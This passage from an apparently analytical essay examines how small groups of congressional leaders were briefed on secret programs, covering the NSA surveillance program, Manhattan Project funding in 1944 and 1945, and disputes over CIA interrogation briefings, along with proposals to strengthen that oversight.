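Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at any of these briefings suggested that the NSA should stop. He also said that he did more than "flip through slides" and that the sessions lasted as long as members had questions. His account is some evidence that the leaders accepted the program. But he was defending a program he had helped design and then run, and it is hard to call for an end to a program without understanding it well enough to judge it.

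### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller described himself as in that position. On 17 July 2003, after a briefing that Vice President Dick Cheney attended, he wrote Cheney a letter by hand. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the Senate committee's secure offices as a record.

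Rockefeller released his letter to Vice President Cheney in December 2005. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, responded that he did not remember Rockefeller objecting at the briefings they had attended together, and that senators have real means of influencing the executive branch. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller had said that he could not endorse the program, which is different from asking Cheney to end it, and then kept the secret for more than two years. But the letter makes it hard to count Rockefeller among those who agreed, because he had told Cheney in writing that he was withholding his endorsement and why.

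Events inside the Justice Department suggest what a lawyer might have told him. For more than a year and a half, the legal case for the program depended on one lawyer, John Yoo of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The White House did not let anyone else in that office work on the legal case, and Yoo's superior did not know about the program. After Yoo left in May 2003, two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and later Jack Goldsmith, read his memoranda.

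They soon found problems with Yoo's argument that FISA did not expressly apply to wartime operations. He had not mentioned a section of the act that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That provision made it hard to argue that the act did not cover wartime. In August 2003, a month after Rockefeller's letter, Philbin told Attorney General John Ashcroft that the legal analysis was flawed.

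Even without seeing Yoo's memoranda, a Senate lawyer who knew the outline of the program could have found the 15-day rule in a public statute and asked how the program complied with it. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's strict controls on access had undermined the department's ability to do its legal work in the early years. The controls on Congress were tighter still.

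Some members were better equipped than Rockefeller. Harman had trained as a lawyer, and Goss had been a CIA officer. But Yoo was an expert too, and other people found his errors only when they could check his work.

### The meeting of 10 March 2004

By early March 2004 the Justice Department's lawyers had concluded that some of the program's activities lacked legal support. Bush's current authorization would expire on 11 March. Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, so his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. At the White House on 9 March, Comey said that he could not support renewing certain activities unless the administration modified them. Cheney warned that Comey would be risking thousands of lives.

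The next morning Bush told Cheney to call in the congressional leaders. All eight came to the White House Situation Room late that afternoon, hours before the authorization ran out. Dennis Hastert and Pelosi led the two parties in the House, and Bill Frist and Tom Daschle led them in the Senate. Goss, Harman, Roberts and Rockefeller came from the intelligence committees.

Nobody from the Justice Department attended, because the White House had not invited anyone. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said the purpose was to tell the leaders that the law needed changing, not to describe or resolve the legal dispute. The leaders learned of Comey's refusal to certify the program from the people who disagreed with him.

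Most of what is publicly known about the discussion comes from Gonzales. He said Bush had directed him to make a record of it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008). He wrote his notes in a spiral notebook within a few days, mainly to set down the leaders' reactions.

By his account, Bush appeared briefly to stress the meeting's importance, and Cheney then chaired it. Hayden described the program. After the briefers left, the others discussed legislation that would allow it to continue. Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, remarked that it "would be hard to explain" if another attack occurred that the program could have stopped. He asked whether anyone had reservations, and no one objected. Cheney then said he was hearing that they should go ahead for 30 to 45 days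 and see whether there was a legislative solution.

The notes also record comments from individual leaders, which the inspectors general summarized.

| Leader | Reaction in Gonzales's notes |
|---|---|
| Hastert (R) | Felt an obligation to use the program |
| Roberts (R) | Felt the same obligation; said Comey "should be fired" if he would not certify the program |
| Harman (D) | Wanted another branch of government to have a role, possibly the FISA court |
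| Daschle (D) | Thought Congress could not pass a law without the program becoming very public |
| Rockefeller (D) | Was concerned about privacy; officials told him of 39 steps the NSA followed to protect it |
| Pelosi (D) | Was concerned about giving the president "total discretion" and wanted any new law to need periodic renewal; said to tell Comey that "everyone is comfortable and the program should go forward" |

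### Consensus or silence

On 24 July 2007 Gonzales, by then attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the "consensus in the room" had been to continue the activities, "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied there had been a consensus. Pelosi's office quoted her as saying she had "made clear my disagreement with what the White House was asking". The New York Sun's *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program* reported that the lawmakers who attended were divided over Gonzales's account. Arlen Specter, the senior Republican on the committee, told Gonzales at the hearing that he did not find his testimony credible.

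The Justice Department's inspector general did not interview the leaders because he considered that beyond the scope of his review. The conflict between Gonzales's notes and the leaders' later denials therefore remains unresolved.

The notes deserve some weight because Gonzales wrote them more than three years before anyone argued about them in public, and he included doubts that he would probably have left out if he were inventing a consensus. The denials came from three Democrats when the program had become deeply controversial.

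The most important line in Gonzales's notes, about everyone being comfortable, is also the least reliable. Gonzales told the inspectors general that he first left a gap in the passage about Pelosi, then added the line a day or so later, after recalling what she had said. It does not fit easily with the worries he had already attributed to her or with her own account. If the usual rules applied, none of the leaders had notes to compare with his.

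The ban on notes is supposed to keep secrets safe. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that Gonzales took his notes home, where he had no approved place to store them, and later kept them in an office safe that was not secure enough for such material. Members of Congress took no such risk, but they had no record of what they had said.

Even if the notes are accurate in every detail, the leaders accepted only a short extension while the administration sought a change in the law. Daschle doubted that Congress could make the change in secret, and Congress did not amend FISA to cover this kind of surveillance until August 2007. The morning after the meeting, Bush signed a new authorization, which Gonzales certified in place of the attorney general. In it, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode any law to the contrary, including FISA. Nothing in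 the published account of the meeting suggests that the leaders had agreed to that.

The silence after Card's question is also weak evidence of agreement. He had just reminded the leaders how they would look if there were another attack. The program was about to expire, and the lawyers who could have explained the case against renewing it were not in the room. A leader who said nothing may have agreed, been unsure, or wanted to avoid blame.

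### The objections that changed the program

After the meeting, Gonzales and Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Gonzales recalled that he may have told Ashcroft that officials had met with congressional leaders about a legislative fix. If he did, he was using the briefing to win an official's approval that same day, well before the government cited such briefings in legal arguments. Ashcroft did not sign. According to Comey, Ashcroft explained his legal concerns and then said that Comey was the acting attorney general.

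On 12 March Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, each spoke to Bush in person. Both had drafted letters of resignation, and several other senior officials were thinking of leaving. Mueller had also written that he would withdraw the FBI from the program. On 17 March, a week after the leaders' meeting, Bush modified some of the activities and discontinued others that the Justice Department considered legally unsupported.

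Comey and Mueller had no veto either. When Comey pressed his objections in writing on 16 March, Gonzales answered that the president had already settled the law for the executive branch. Yet the objections succeeded a day later, for reasons that help explain why the leaders had achieved so little. The two men could rely on lawyers who had studied the program for months. They also reached Bush himself, who Comey thought had not been fully informed of the department's concerns.

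The leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI could also draw attention to the program without revealing anything classified. If they had resigned together, people would have wanted to know why. Mueller's agents investigated leads from the program, so his withdrawal would have damaged it. The NSA did not need Rockefeller or Pelosi to do anything, and a congressional leader who stopped attending briefings would only have known less.

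The surveillance continued in modified form, and the NSA moved its activities under court orders in stages between July 2004 and January 2007. The full intelligence committees and the public learned of the interceptions because The New York Times published a series of articles in December 2005.

### When members have objected successfully

Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House committee under Bush, criticized members who said they had been powerless. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told The Hill in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, he recalled complaining to Bush at least once and getting a policy changed. The account does not identify the policy, so it is hard to judge how much Hoekstra achieved. He was also a senior member of the president's party.

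According to press accounts, the Bush administration planned for the CIA to covertly help favored candidates in Iraq's January 2005 election, but dropped the plan after Pelosi, then in the opposition, objected strongly. The White House later said that Bush had decided against covertly helping individual candidates. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 2005 that the administration had gone ahead through other channels. If he was right, Pelosi had no reliable way of finding out.

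If the reports of her success are correct, circumstances favored her. She learned of the plan before the election, when dropping it was still easy. An experienced politician doesn't need a lawyer or engineer to decide whether the United States should secretly take sides in an election it is presenting to the world as free. Exposure would also have been ruinous, since it would have given Iraqis reason to distrust whoever won. Even if she never threatened to disclose anything, the administration might reasonably have worried about proceeding over a party leader's strong objection.

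The NSA program was already running when the first four members heard of it, and its legality depended on details of law and technology. The administration believed that people might die if the program stopped. Hoekstra said that a member could raise concerns about it. But officials could answer with facts that the member had no way to check.

These cases do not show how often objections succeed. A successful objection may remain secret because the operation it stopped never took place. Members also have good reason to publicize the times they stood up to a president, and officials have reason to recall that nobody complained.

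### A Gang of Eight committee

Congress could strengthen the eight by giving them formal powers. In *Turf Wars*, an article in the Yale Law and Policy Review, Block (2020) proposed that Congress turn them into a permanent joint committee that could sue the executive branch and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify.

The proposal addresses cases in which a president keeps an intelligence activity other than covert action from the two intelligence committees. The law gives Congress no way to enforce the committees' right to be told about these activities. Individual members can rarely enforce it either, because courts usually hold that they lack standing, the personal stake needed to sue. For this reason, a federal appeals court in 2020 rejected a suit by 215 members of Congress against President Trump. Block argues that a committee would have a better chance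 if Congress had explicitly authorized it to sue on behalf of the whole institution.

Such a committee might have helped with the NSA program, which looked more like intelligence collection than covert action. The leaders could have demanded the legal memoranda. A lawsuit, or even the threat of one, might have forced the administration to brief all members of the intelligence committees.

It would do less about a covert action that the president has properly reported to the eight, since the president would not be withholding anything unlawfully, and it would leave Baker's provision in place. Lawsuits are slow, and judges tend to be cautious about national security, though Block maintains that they would not simply defer to the president. Each party would hold four seats, so under ordinary majority rules either one could block the committee. In March 2004, when Roberts wanted Comey fired and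 Harman wanted a court involved, the eight might well have split evenly.

Block also observes that leaders lack the time and resources to review large volumes of information. A permanent committee could employ a few cleared lawyers and technical experts to do it. Such staff would address Rockefeller's complaint more directly than the right to sue, and Congress could provide them without creating a new committee. Congress would only have to write the briefing rules it expected to write in 1980 and insist that the executive branch follow them.

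### Deliberation and the power to refuse

The NSA briefings did not meet the condition of deliberation. The members could question Hayden for as long as they liked, but they could not check his answers with anyone else. Daniel would be in a similar position if the broker answered every question about the contract but did not let him show it to a lawyer. The failure was worst on 10 March 2004. The government's lawyers had found serious faults in the program, but the leaders had to respond without hearing from those lawyers.

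The leaders could not veto a plan, but they could try to persuade the administration to drop it. Their influence could be considerable when the plan had not yet begun, when their objection was political, or when the president needed their goodwill. None of these conditions held for most of the time the NSA program was secret. A leader who still objected after speaking to the administration could not stop or delay the surveillance without telling people whom the administration had excluded.

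The two weaknesses also made each other worse. The briefing rules kept members from getting expert advice, and without that advice they could not be sure enough of their objections to justify breaking the rules. Withholding money is the only refusal Congress can make without the president's agreement, and whether it can still do so when a program is secret depends on how many members have to know what they are paying for.

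## Funding a secret program: the atomic bomb briefings of 1944 and 1945

Withholding money is the strongest way Congress can refuse a program, because under the Constitution no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that sets aside a sum for a purpose. Opponents can leave a program without funds by stopping one chamber from passing the appropriation, which gives the president no bill to veto. Banning the program would take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

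The need for money also changes the effect of the leaders' silence. The NSA program continued if they said nothing, but a program that has run out of money stops unless Congress acts. The administration therefore has to ask members for help, and they can refuse.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the closest precedent for a large secret technology program that a few leaders approved. Some people now propose to repeat it for AI. The intelligence committees did not exist during the war, so officials chose which members of Congress to tell.

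### Money that Congress had already voted

The project began with $6,000, which the Army and Navy transferred in February 1940 to buy materials for uranium research, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. By the end of 1941, broad policy was the responsibility of Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. According to the Atomic Archive, Bush's report to him had itemized $500 million in spending, and the investment eventually exceeded $2 billion.

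At first, the project needed no new vote because Congress had already given the War Department huge sums for the war. The money came from a budget category called "Engineer Service, Army". General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, later wrote that the department gave him funds it already had whenever he needed them (quoted at length in Pry 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*). Members of Congress did not have to know about a bomb to vote for this money, so control of the budget gave Congress no control over the project until its costs outgrew the accounts that officials could already use.

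Groves let people, including members of Congress, know only what their jobs required. Senator Harry Truman was the best placed to challenge this rule because he chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production. The committee had decided to visit the installation near Pasco, Washington, where the project was building its plutonium plant, but the War Department refused to allow it. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in that state. The Office of Censorship quickly got newspapers to withdraw the story, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

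Stimson persuaded Truman to leave the matter until after the war. Truman's committee could issue subpoenas, but he accepted the word of a cabinet secretary he had reason to trust. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

### The meeting with House leaders

By early 1944 officials estimated that the project would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July. They could not take that much from existing accounts, so they consulted Roosevelt, who directed Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

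On 18 February Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, in his office, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost to date and the amount needed to finish it. Bush explained the science and how destructive an atomic weapon was likely to be. Marshall described how such bombs might help win the war.

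The visitors wanted the leaders to provide the money and to keep other members from finding out what it was for. At the meeting, the leaders agreed to both. They said the weapon was worth its high cost and promised to find a way to handle the request in committee without revealing its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring".

According to Groves's later account, the department was to tell Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it had placed the money, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had gone over the subject with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question those items. The National Counterintelligence Center's list of those present does not include Groves, so he was probably repeating what others had told him, but his account fits what the committee did afterwards.

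### The meeting with Senate leaders

Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators in June. Marshall was out of town, so Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took his place. The senators were Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. According to Stimson, they were "very much impressed" and promised to help, to keep absolutely silent, and to prevent public discussion of what the money was for.

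The lawmakers had little chance to prepare. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going, as the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never heard the words "fission" or "fusion" before that day. Rayburn said he had not heard of Bush before February.

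Seven members of Congress had now heard what the project was for. Four of them held posts that would put them in today's Gang of Eight. Thomas and Bridges were included because they oversaw the Army's budget, but no seat in today's group is reserved for an appropriator.

Even this small group was not completely secure. Rayburn told a historian that he once noticed one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet. Wartime censorship would have made the story hard to publish in any case. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. By February 1943, a year before Rayburn's briefing, American counterintelligence agents had learned that Soviet agents were obtaining information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley.

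### Hiding the sums in the Army budget

Most of the project's money before July 1945 came from two headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Edmondson found that the hearing report on the 1944 military spending bill explained the second heading with a bland paragraph about modern equipment for the armed forces. She puts the amount for the bomb at $800 million. She found no record of anyone in either chamber questioning the item during the floor debates.

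The historian Barton Bernstein has accused Edmondson of making errors and presenting well-known history as a discovery in her original newspaper article, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). But her finding about the debates agrees with the official history, in which the leaders kept the vast majority of members ignorant of the project for the rest of 1944.

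Some appropriators knew slightly more than their colleagues. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told Stimson that he and Marshall had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They did so off the record in closed sessions, to explain why the department needed so much money under these two headings. The members knew they were paying for something large and secret, but not that it was a bomb.

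Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for. Tydings said the committee replied by asking whether a billion would be enough. He told this story after the bomb had worked, and his account may be embellished.

### Engel's threat

By February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents. Patterson reported rumors of great waste and a "growing restlessness and impatience" among the members.

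Early that month the War Department ran short of money under "Expediting Production". Patterson and Richards asked a House appropriations subcommittee for permission to move other department funds there. They said that the project was most secret, that they were working on it at the president's direction, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. That was more than half of what the project would cost by the end of 1946. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee showed no sign of opposition.

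Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, inspected military sites at his own expense, looking for waste. Officials had already talked him out of visiting the project once. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the committee. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly respected people backed it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

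The House was due to debate the bill the following Wednesday. Taber and another friendly Republican urged Patterson to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended that Stimson agree. Stimson looked to Rayburn for help, but the Speaker was away, so Stimson and Taber met with Engel. Engel agreed not to object on the floor after they promised him a visit to some of the project's installations.

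Engel had only one vote, and he did not know that the project was building a bomb. But he could object in public the week the department needed its money, and the leaders' private promises could not prevent that. In this respect he was in a stronger position than Jay Rockefeller in 2003, when the NSA program could continue whatever Rockefeller did. Engel used his leverage to ask about extravagance because the rumors he had heard were only about that.

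Stimson and Groves expected more trouble of this kind, and on 10 April they went to the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee to prepare for visits. Patterson had suggested that the leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability". Instead, Rayburn helped select five members of the House Appropriations Committee, who went in May with Truman's consent. They were its chairman, Clarence Cannon, and Engel, Taber, George Mahon and J. Buell Snyder. Groves and the project's district engineer showed them around for two days.

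They returned convinced that the project had spent its money well and ready to support the next year's request. Groves wrote that they even asked whether he needed more. Edmondson treats his recollections with some caution, and she found no record of what Engel thought. No senators saw any of the plants until after Japan surrendered. Groves put the project's total allocation at about $2.3 billion, of which it had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946.

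### Using the bomb

No one appears to have asked these members whether the United States should use the bomb. According to accounts of the meetings, officials asked them for money and silence, and they promised to provide both.

The leaders must have understood that the weapon was meant to be used. Marshall had told the House leaders how it might help win the war, and Thomas remembered hearing that a single plane would drop it. On this view, agreeing to build the bomb included agreeing to use it, just as a legislator who votes for tanks in wartime does not expect another vote before the Army sends them into battle.

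But when the leaders agreed in 1944 to pay for the bomb, they did not know most of what mattered to the decision. Scientists had not shown that it would work, and nobody could say whether it would be needed, which country it would be used against, or whether it would destroy a military base or a city. The project had begun partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first test in July. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki three days later.

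Truman's briefing in April 1945 shows how much more officials could tell someone they expected to make decisions. The briefing used a memorandum that Groves had written for Stimson two days earlier. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The 23-page memorandum also covered the plan of operations for using the weapon, other countries' interest in atomic research, and plans for after the war, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. No account of the 1944 meetings mentions a plan of operations.

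Truman did not need the leaders' consent to use the bomb. Congress had declared war on Japan in December 1941, and presidents choose the weapons in a declared war. His authority came from that public vote, not from the private meetings about money. Some members of Congress still distinguish between acquiring nuclear weapons and using them. Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, names these as two separate matters that Congress has a responsibility to shape.

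### The Reserve for Contingencies

Congress now funds secret programs through a more regular process. The published intelligence and defense bills refer to classified annexes, which list the programs and the amount for each. Members can arrange to read the annexes in secure rooms, so a member today has a better chance than Engel had of finding out where the money goes.

A new covert action will often not be in an annex because its first money comes from the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, a fund for needs that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the budget. Congress appropriates money for the fund each year, and the CIA can then spend it on a covert action without asking for approval, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2013. The executive branch generally has to ask Congress to refill the fund every year.

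The reserve removes the pressure that brought Stimson to Rayburn's office. He needed the leaders' active help to get the money through Congress, and they could have refused by doing nothing. A president who notifies the eight today usually has enough money to begin. Congress's vote to fill the reserve also does not show that it agreed to the action, because it may have voted before anyone had thought of the action.

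To cut off the money, the eight would have to go through several steps:

1. The president reports a finding to the eight, and the CIA starts the action with money from the reserve.
2. The eight tell the president that they object. If the action continues, they wait for the CIA's next budget request.
3. The chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees tell their colleagues about the action and ask them to shrink the reserve or forbid spending on it.
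4. The appropriations committees, which provide the money that the intelligence committees authorize, make the same change in their own bills.
5. Both chambers pass the bills with the change in them. The president can veto them, but a veto does not refill the reserve.

Every step after the second depends on telling other members. A committee chair has only one vote, and the rest of the committee has no reason to cut a fund that pays for emergencies unless someone explains what is wrong. A chair might propose a smaller reserve on the pretext of saving money, but the CIA would defend its request, and the chair could not respond without giving the real reason, which the briefing rules forbid.

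It is much easier to approve a program secretly than to block one secretly through the budget, even when the same people are deciding. Rayburn could get a program funded by telling a few colleagues not to ask questions, while members who want to cut a program's funding have to prompt questions about it.

The process is also slow. A raid is over long before the next budget, and an action that begins just after Congress has filled the reserve may have most of a year's money available. If Congress passes its spending bills late, as it often does, a temporary law may continue the previous year's funding, including money for the reserve. Cutting the whole reserve would also take money from covert actions that the eight support, so they would do better to ask for a ban on the particular action. The National Security Act prohibits intelligence agencies from spending any funds on an activity for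 which Congress has denied funding, so the CIA could not legally pay for the banned action from another account.

Officials may find money that Congress has not appropriated. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA and other intelligence agencies from supporting the Nicaraguan rebels' war. Reagan's staff got around the ban partly by using profits from arms sales to Iran.

### What agreeing to fund authorized

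The leaders of 1944 came closer to consenting than the leaders who heard about the NSA program. Officials told them the project's purpose, its rough cost, and how powerful the weapon might be. They could have refused, because the department needed their help. But they agreed on the spot, relying on the word of the officials who wanted the money, and no account describes them consulting an independent scientist or asking for time.

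Bush later defended such decisions in a 1949 book, writing that Congress had been able to commit billions to the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This is a fair description of delegation, and a legislature could hardly work without it. It supports the leaders' agreement to finish the bomb and keep it secret while the war lasted, because both were part of handling a wartime appropriation, which the other members had trusted them to do.

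The rest of Congress agreed to less than the briefed leaders did. When members voted for "Expediting Production", they made the spending lawful, but they could not have been deciding whether to build an atomic bomb, because nobody had told them that this was the choice.

No one asked the seven leaders who should control atomic weapons after the war. Congress took up that question in public after the atomic bombings of Japan, and in 1946 it transferred the Army's atomic program to a new civilian commission.

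## Disputes over what was said: the CIA interrogation briefings

Unlike the officials and lawmakers who met about the atomic bomb in 1944, whose accounts broadly agree, the people who took part in the CIA's first briefings on interrogation, in September 2002, disagree about the most important fact, whether the agency said it was waterboarding prisoners. In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. One senator's office says the agency told him it was using the practice. Another senator, who attended the same briefing, says he heard nothing about it. Nancy Pelosi says CIA officers told her only that such methods were legal and might be used later.

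### September 2002

On 17 September 2001 President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects in secret. The document he signed did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In the spring of 2002 the agency took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. In July it asked the Justice Department to approve a set of coercive methods, which it came to call "enhanced interrogation techniques", and on 1 August the department approved ten of them for use on Abu Zubaydah. CIA interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month, according to a Justice Department memo cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods*.

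CIA officers briefed Porter Goss and Pelosi, the leaders of the House intelligence committee, on 4 September, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, the leaders of the Senate committee, on 27 September. These dates come from the CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a list of forty briefings and hearings that the agency compiled seven years later. The agency listed four committee aides as present, so these members had someone to talk to afterwards, unlike Jay Rockefeller after his NSA briefing. One of the Senate aides was Alfred Cumming, apparently the same man who later analyzed the NSA briefings for the Congressional Research Service.

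In late November Graham asked that his committee make its own assessment of the interrogations. The CIA did not respond to his requests for more information that year, and its officials noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January. His successor as chairman, Pat Roberts, heard about the request at a briefing on 4 February 2003. Emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010), a post on a blog critical of the agency, quotes the CIA's memo of the briefing and concludes that Roberts dropped the idea as soon as the agency discouraged it.

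### February 2003 and Harman's letter

The CIA's account of what it told Roberts is much more specific than its account of the September briefings. The agency wrote that its officers described the techniques "in considerable detail", including "how the water board was used". The next day they briefed Goss and Jane Harman, who had replaced Pelosi as the committee's senior Democrat a few weeks earlier. The officers told Goss and Harman that the agency had videotaped Abu Zubaydah and would destroy the tapes once its inspector general finished a review.

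The February briefing is a better test of consent than the September one because of its timing. In March 2003 the CIA captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, and waterboarded him too. If the agency's account is right, Roberts already knew that it used waterboarding and could have objected before it did so again.

Harman wrote to Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, on 10 February. Her office published both sides of the exchange in *Lawmaker Had Urged CIA in February 2003 Letter to Preserve Tape* (2008). She accepted that lawyers had reviewed the techniques but wanted to know whether anyone had examined the policy as rigorously as the law. She asked, "Have enhanced techniques been authorized and approved by the President?"

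She also urged the CIA to keep the tapes. She wrote that even if the law did not require this, the tapes would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate" if anyone later questioned it.

Emptywheel reported that CIA officials met with the White House about how to respond. Muller's answer, dated 28 February, had only one substantive paragraph. He repeated that executive branch lawyers had found the techniques lawful "in the appropriate circumstances". He declined to discuss policy but said it was "fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed it. He did not mention the tapes or say whether the president had approved anything.

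Harman was right to ask about the president. The Senate study found no CIA record of an officer briefing Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. Republicans on the committee disputed the study's conclusions about the White House, and Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he had approved the techniques.

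Her letter asked questions but did not tell the agency to stop, so it was not a refusal. But it shows, without relying on anyone's memory, that she had not simply gone along with the program. It also establishes some of what the officers told her, because she repeated it to them five days later and Muller did not correct her.

The CIA destroyed 92 videotapes in 2005. In additional views published with the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, Rockefeller wrote that the agency did so against explicit directions from the White House and the Director of National Intelligence. According to the ACLU's *Chronology of Videotapes* (2009), a CIA lawyer had watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that they matched the Justice Department's guidance and the written record. Nobody could check his report after the tapes were destroyed. Harman could not discuss her warning in public until December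 2007, when Hayden, by then the CIA's director, acknowledged that the tapes were gone.

### The full committees

Until October 2005, the CIA's list shows briefings only for leaders of the intelligence committees. That autumn the agency also briefed Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, and a few members with other responsibilities, including Senators Ted Stevens and Thad Cochran of the defense appropriations subcommittee. None of the list's forty entries names a sitting Speaker of the House. In all, the agency listed 13 members who heard about the techniques in the four years before 6 September 2006.

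Bush revealed the program in a speech that day. Only hours earlier, Hayden had briefed the full Senate and House committees, naming all 13 techniques then on the agency's list to the House members. By then, 117 of the 119 people known to have been in CIA custody had already been detained. JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010) reported that, according to newly released documents, the agency briefed at least 68 members between 2001 and 2007. Most of them were evidently briefed after the program became public.

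Several senators soon objected. John McCain told the CIA that he considered waterboarding and sleep deprivation to be torture, and Dianne Feinstein, Chuck Hagel, Ron Wyden and Russ Feingold wrote to express concern. The agency still told the Justice Department that no senator had objected, according to the Senate committee's press release (copy in emails of the Department of Justice, 2014). Hayden told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program," not the CIA's or the president's.

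Hayden treated the committees' knowledge as if it were the country's agreement, although members had told him in writing that they disagreed. In February 2008 both chambers passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed it on 8 March.

That vote shows that it was unsafe to infer the view of Congress from the silence of a few members. It does not prove that Congress would have stopped the program in 2002. Feinstein, who chaired the committee when it produced the study, recalled in her foreword that fear of another attack had been widespread and that political leaders had pressed the CIA to do whatever it could to prevent one.

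### The CIA's list and its errors

The dispute over who had known what began in earnest in April 2009, after President Obama released Justice Department memos on the interrogation techniques. Peter Hoekstra, by then the senior Republican on the House committee, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that leading Democrats had heard about the program from the start. He asked the Director of National Intelligence for a list of everyone who had attended a briefing. The CIA searched its paper and electronic files and sent him one in early May, according to a timeline in Emptywheel's *Why Is Pat Roberts So Quiet* (2009).

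Leon Panetta, the agency's new director, cautioned that Hoekstra and the committee would have to decide for themselves whether the list was accurate. It drew on memoranda that officers had completed at the time and on notes of "the best recollections of those individuals", he wrote in a letter reproduced in Emptywheel's *CIA Lying to ABC about Torture Again, ABC Reporting It Uncritically Again* (2009). He offered to let their staff read the memoranda at the CIA.

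Graham had already found mistakes in the dates the CIA gave for his briefings. When the memos came out, he asked the agency when it had briefed him, and it gave him four dates, two in April and two in September 2002. As in the dispute over the White House meeting of March 2004, part of the evidence came from a spiral notebook. Graham recorded his days in such notebooks, and he told a television interviewer that he had found no briefing on three of the four dates (transcript in Crooks and Liars 2009). The CIA checked and agreed with him, which left only 27 September as a briefing date.

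The list itself shows other errors. The agency recorded a briefing for Goss as a member of the House committee in March 2005, when he had been running the CIA for about six months. It could not name the briefers for seven entries. NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list* reported three more apparent mistakes. The agency admitted one and denied the other two.

Not every criticism of the list holds up. Emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors* objected that the agency used "enhanced interrogation techniques" throughout, although it had not adopted the term until 2004. But Harman wrote about "enhanced techniques" in February 2003, so a similar term was already in use.

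The memoranda behind the list were less complete than Panetta's letter implied. In July 2004 Stanley Moskowitz, who headed the CIA's congressional affairs office, listed four relevant briefings from 2003. He attached a finished memorandum for only one, the Roberts briefing, and wrote that the rest were "being finalized", according to Emptywheel's *Did the White House Review CIA's Records on Congressional Briefings* (2010). The entry for the Goss and Harman briefing contained little more than "Pls see attached notes". According to Emptywheel, the agency did not close that record until 2007, after Moskowitz had died.

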